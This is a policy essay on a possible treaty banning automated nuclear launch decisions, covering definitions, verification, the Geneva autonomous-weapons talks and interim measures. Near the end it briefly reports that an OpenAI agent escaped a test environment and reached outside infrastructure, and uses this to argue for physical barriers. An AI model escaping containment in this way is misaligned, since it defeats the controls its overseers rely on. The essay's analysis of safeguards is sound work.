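The declaration's treaty clause uses the terms "artificial intelligence", "reckless" and "meaningful human control" without defining them. A drafter might do best not to define the first two.

Starting a treaty by defining the technology is probably a mistake. The definition in Mennesson and Harjani's paper for RSIS, a Singapore institute, covers only trained systems, so it would miss Perimeter. A definition broad enough to include Perimeter might also cover ordinary warning software that has run for decades.

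Governments got around this problem in the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their experts described what a weapon does instead of what it is made of. The working draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), applies to systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator", even if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand.

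A nuclear version could ban any system able to judge that an attack is under way, choose a response and send the launch order without a person intervening in those tasks. If it borrowed the draft's second provision, an automatic retaliation system would be illegal even if a president had set its parameters and switched it on during a crisis, a case the Rome Declaration leaves open. The ban would not cover Perimeter, because a duty officer makes the launch.

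A treaty would do better to leave out the word "reckless". Legally, recklessness depends on what a government knew of the danger, and no court is likely to see the test records of a nuclear command system, so each government would judge its own conduct. Daryl Kimball offered more exact rules to the assembly at Castel Gandolfo, in remarks published by the Arms Control Association. He said that software that assists early warning and launch systems should stay physically disconnected from launch authority, and that AI should not select targets for nuclear war plans or choose new ones once a nuclear war has begun. Under his proposal, command systems should also have "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use or escalation until a human approves it.

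"Meaningful human control" is harder to drop, since it is the purpose of the treaty. In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Nikita Gryazin sets a minimum standard under which leaders must know when an assessment comes from AI and have the authority and time to disregard it. The treaty can require an on-screen label for AI assessments and forbid any procedure that penalises leaders for disregarding them or prevents them from doing so. Rules on software cannot give leaders the time, so the treaty would also need a clause on alert levels.

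| Possible clause | Drafting problem | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| A person must order each launch | Whether an order given in advance counts | Very little |
| No physical link between AI and launch authority | Where launch authority begins in a shared network | Cables and equipment, if inspectors were let in |
| No AI selection of nuclear targets | How much sorting by software amounts to selection | Nothing, because war plans are secret |
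| Labels on AI assessments | Data that AI filtered at an earlier stage | Nothing without access to the displays |
| Lower alert levels | How much extra time is enough | Some measures, such as storing warheads away from missiles |

The easiest clauses to write might not do the most good. Software with no connection to the launch system could still give a president a false warning that an attack had begun. The ban on target selection would address more of the danger Kimball described, but planners already use computers to sort targets, so someone would have to decide at what point that counts as selection.

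### Checking software that nobody may see

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that the other side can count. In the same remarks, Kimball proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers. Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, China has an estimated 550 including unfilled silos, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. Kimball noted that states could check the freeze fairly easily from a distance, using their own intelligence. Satellites can photograph a silo, but the images would not show whether the program that assesses an attack uses fixed rules or a trained model.

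An inspector inside the command centre could verify little more. The host could show one program and run another, or install an update the next day. Reading a trained model's code would reveal little about how it would behave in a crisis, and there are few real crises to test it against. Even the owner may not know how the model would behave. Mennesson and Harjani warn that tampering with training data can stay hidden until a crisis, and they consider checks on the software's integrity critical to any confidence in it.

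Governments also have a strong reason to keep inspectors from examining their code. Anyone who learned how a country's software recognises an attack could disguise an attack or fake one. This would endanger both sides, because a state that feared its warning system had been compromised might launch earlier.

It is weaker against other kinds of checking. Inspectors could in principle confirm the absence of a cable without reading any software, though they would still have to enter a very sensitive building. A government could describe its rules for human approval, and how it trains the officers who apply them, without saying how its sensors work. Gryazin wants confidence-building measures that do not disclose sensitive nuclear systems. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI tools they use in nuclear command and what they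 have done to reduce the risks. The group would also discuss whether to limit those tools further. It could catch contradictions and ask awkward questions, but it could not verify the reports.

States have sometimes made commitments they could not verify. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries, although crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement was a useful political signal but gave very little physical protection. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons is a more worrying precedent. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a large secret weapons programme.

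### Cheating, sovereignty and lost benefits

Fear that an enemy will cheat already affects talks on military AI. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes governments looking for responsible restrictions that a less responsible opponent could not exploit. The fear is reasonable on a conventional battlefield, because a drone that fires without waiting for an operator may destroy one that waits.

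The advantage of cheating is much less obvious for nuclear launches. A state that secretly let a machine order retaliation would save a few minutes, which matters little if it has submarines that can survive a first strike. The machine would not deter enemies, because they would not know about it. The state would also risk launching on its own false alarm. A government therefore has good reason to keep people in charge of its launches even if it suspects that a rival does not.

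A state would gain more from cheating on targeting and intelligence than on launch. AI that tracked a rival's mobile missiles could help plan a strike against them, and a state that gave up such software might fall behind one that kept it. So the objection is strongest against Kimball's ban on target selection and weakest against a ban on automated launch. A drafter could put the launch rule in a treaty that does not depend on trust and leave the targeting rule for a later agreement.

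Russia raised the sovereignty objection in September 2026, at the preparatory meeting for the Geneva conference. Its delegate called human control important but said that states should decide its "specific forms and methods", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate also saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Command arrangements do differ, and a treaty that prescribed how India's political council votes or how Britain's prime minister writes to submarine commanders would fail.

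But a treaty can require a result and let each state choose the method. It could require a deliberate human action before any launch without specifying who must act or how many people must agree. This would answer the reasonable part of Russia's objection. If Russia also wanted to decide for itself what counts as human control, no wording would help, because every party could then declare that it complied.

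Several governments had complained that UN resolution 80/23 neglected AI's benefits. A ban on named functions would meet this complaint better than the resolution did, because all other uses would stay legal. Officers could still use AI to spot a sensor fault or recognise a falling rocket body. Kimball's proposals would have some drawbacks, however. A planner might argue that target-selection software could find options that killed fewer civilians, and physical separation might slow a genuine warning. Neither drawback seems large next to the danger of an unintended launch, but the possible delay is a reason to ban connections only to the launch mechanism, not to the officers' screens.

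### Are voluntary pledges enough?

Supporters of the present approach can point out that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control without a treaty. Negotiations would take years, and governments might use them as an excuse to postpone simpler measures. Treaties can also expire. New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals, did so in 2026.

Kimball considers national policies and executive orders inadequate because governments can change them. For example, in June 2026, shortly before the laureates met, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Chinese report on a Washington Post investigation. The Biden administration had issued the directive in 2023, with requirements for human judgement in checking such weapons. By late September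 the Pentagon had not published the new version. The Trump administration has kept the separate American promise on nuclear launches, but that promise also depends on the government in office.

Even without inspections, a treaty would replace seven differently worded promises with one, require a government to announce its withdrawal, and probably create regular meetings where parties could question one another. Those are modest gains for years of work. Kimball evidently does not think the central promise requires a treaty, since he would accept a commitment made "either through coordinated action or in a binding agreement".

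### The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

The talks on autonomous weapons are the best available evidence of how the major powers treat binding rules on military AI. In October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) identified two main disputes, over what counts as such a weapon and how to ensure human control over it. Less than a year later, governments had agreed on wording for both.

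Their expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report describes the weapons, requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law, and lists ways to reduce risks. Governments reached consensus partly by dropping some requirements. On the last day, according to Tan, American and Russian diplomats succeeded in removing requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that users consider ethics. They also removed a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, which IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports.

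The last of these deletions matters for a nuclear treaty. Kimball wants to ban AI from selecting nuclear targets at all. The two largest nuclear powers had refused to promise even that a person would check targets chosen by AI for conventional weapons. They might accept a stricter rule for nuclear weapons, since the stakes are higher and the strikes far rarer. But that would be an exception to a position they had just defended with about ten lawyers each, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had in the room.

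Some governments also disagreed about what they had accepted. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control at every phase. Turkey added that the work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Similarly, every party to a nuclear treaty could accept "meaningful human control" while several attach statements that the term creates no new obligations.

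The parties to the convention then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of such rules. But the 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection was enough to block negotiations.

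*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks how the wording changed during the final night. Supporters had asked for a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, they were instead proposing to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the result would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

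Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and blames both Russia and the United States. The details of the last hours mostly concern Russia, but *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The meeting's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the outcome a significant achievement. It keeps the subject under discussion until 2028 but is less than most participants wanted.

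Other nuclear-armed states were less hostile. Before the conference, China's delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" and hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Britain wanted to preserve the momentum of the experts' agreement, though its delegate did not call for a treaty. Pakistan told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on what the conference decided. These statements leave room for talks on nuclear command, but none is a promise to negotiate a ban.

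The comparison has limits because armies want autonomous weapons and expect to use them, whereas no government has said it wants a machine to launch nuclear weapons. A ban on automated launch would therefore require the major powers to give up less than a ban on autonomous drones would, and it would need only nine states to be effective. But nuclear command is more secret than almost any conventional weapon. Judging by the Geneva record, a clause on launch alone might be negotiable one day, while a wider treaty on warning, planning and targeting seems out of reach for now.

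A treaty against automating nuclear launch decisions would need at least some of the nine nuclear-armed states in the negotiations from the beginning. A hundred states without nuclear weapons could agree never to automate a launch, but their agreement would not constrain any nuclear command system. Negotiating outside the consensus system therefore makes less sense here than it does for rules on autonomous weapons. Governments have taken that route before, banning landmines and cluster munitions through separate conferences and negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons under the General Assembly.

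### What governments could do without a treaty

Gryazin, who thinks the treaty deserves "serious consideration", would start now with national fail-safe reviews and bilateral agreements on how to communicate in a crisis. Rival governments could later exchange information about how they conduct the reviews (who takes part, how often they happen, and whether they test the software's data) while keeping the findings secret.

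Any government could also build Kimball's firebreaks on its own. Gryazin supports the idea because an OpenAI agent had recently escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The incident shows that assurances about how a model will behave are a poor substitute for barriers that limit what it can reach, though Gryazin adds that it is not evidence that a language model could break into nuclear command.

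Improving communication is the next easiest step. Gryazin recommends testing hotlines regularly, creating them where none exist, and agreeing on procedures for AI incidents and for cyberattacks that disrupt the hotlines. If the United States and China extended their new channel for AI incidents to cover false readings in warning systems, an officer in one capital could ask the other about a suspicious signal before any launch.

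Military exercises can also cause false alarms. Gryazin's model is the Vienna Document, under which members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe exchange military information, give notice of major activities and consult when tensions rise. States could also give notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. China, India and Pakistan do not belong to the organisation, so an arrangement in Asia would need a separate forum.

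The five nuclear-weapon states could commit to human control in a joint statement. In January 2022 they jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. In NTI's *Support for Space Security and Stability*, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group calls for a statement on preventing unintended nuclear use that would reinforce this declaration. Human control would fit naturally into such a statement. The shortest version, that only a person may decide to use nuclear weapons, would require nothing new of the five, since each has already said something close to it. Gryazin suggests a fuller agenda for them, covering human control, communication about incidents and the treatment of AI assessments in warning systems. For now, Russia's refusal to work on risk reduction within the group is an obstacle, so Washington might make faster progress with Beijing alone.

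Publishing doctrines, even short ones, would also help. Resolution 80/23 already calls for them, and Kimball presents reports to an expert group as an extension of that request. A useful doctrine would specify whether a person must confirm each warning before it reaches the leader, whether software may rank strike options, and whether officers can see the data behind the software's advice. States could publish this information without revealing how to defeat a radar.

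Kimball also wants new national laws. Congress could turn its 2024 policy statement into a requirement and ask the Pentagon for an annual classified report on AI in nuclear command. Legislators with the right clearance could check that report in ways that foreign inspectors could not. Few other nuclear-armed states have a legislature with that much power over the military.
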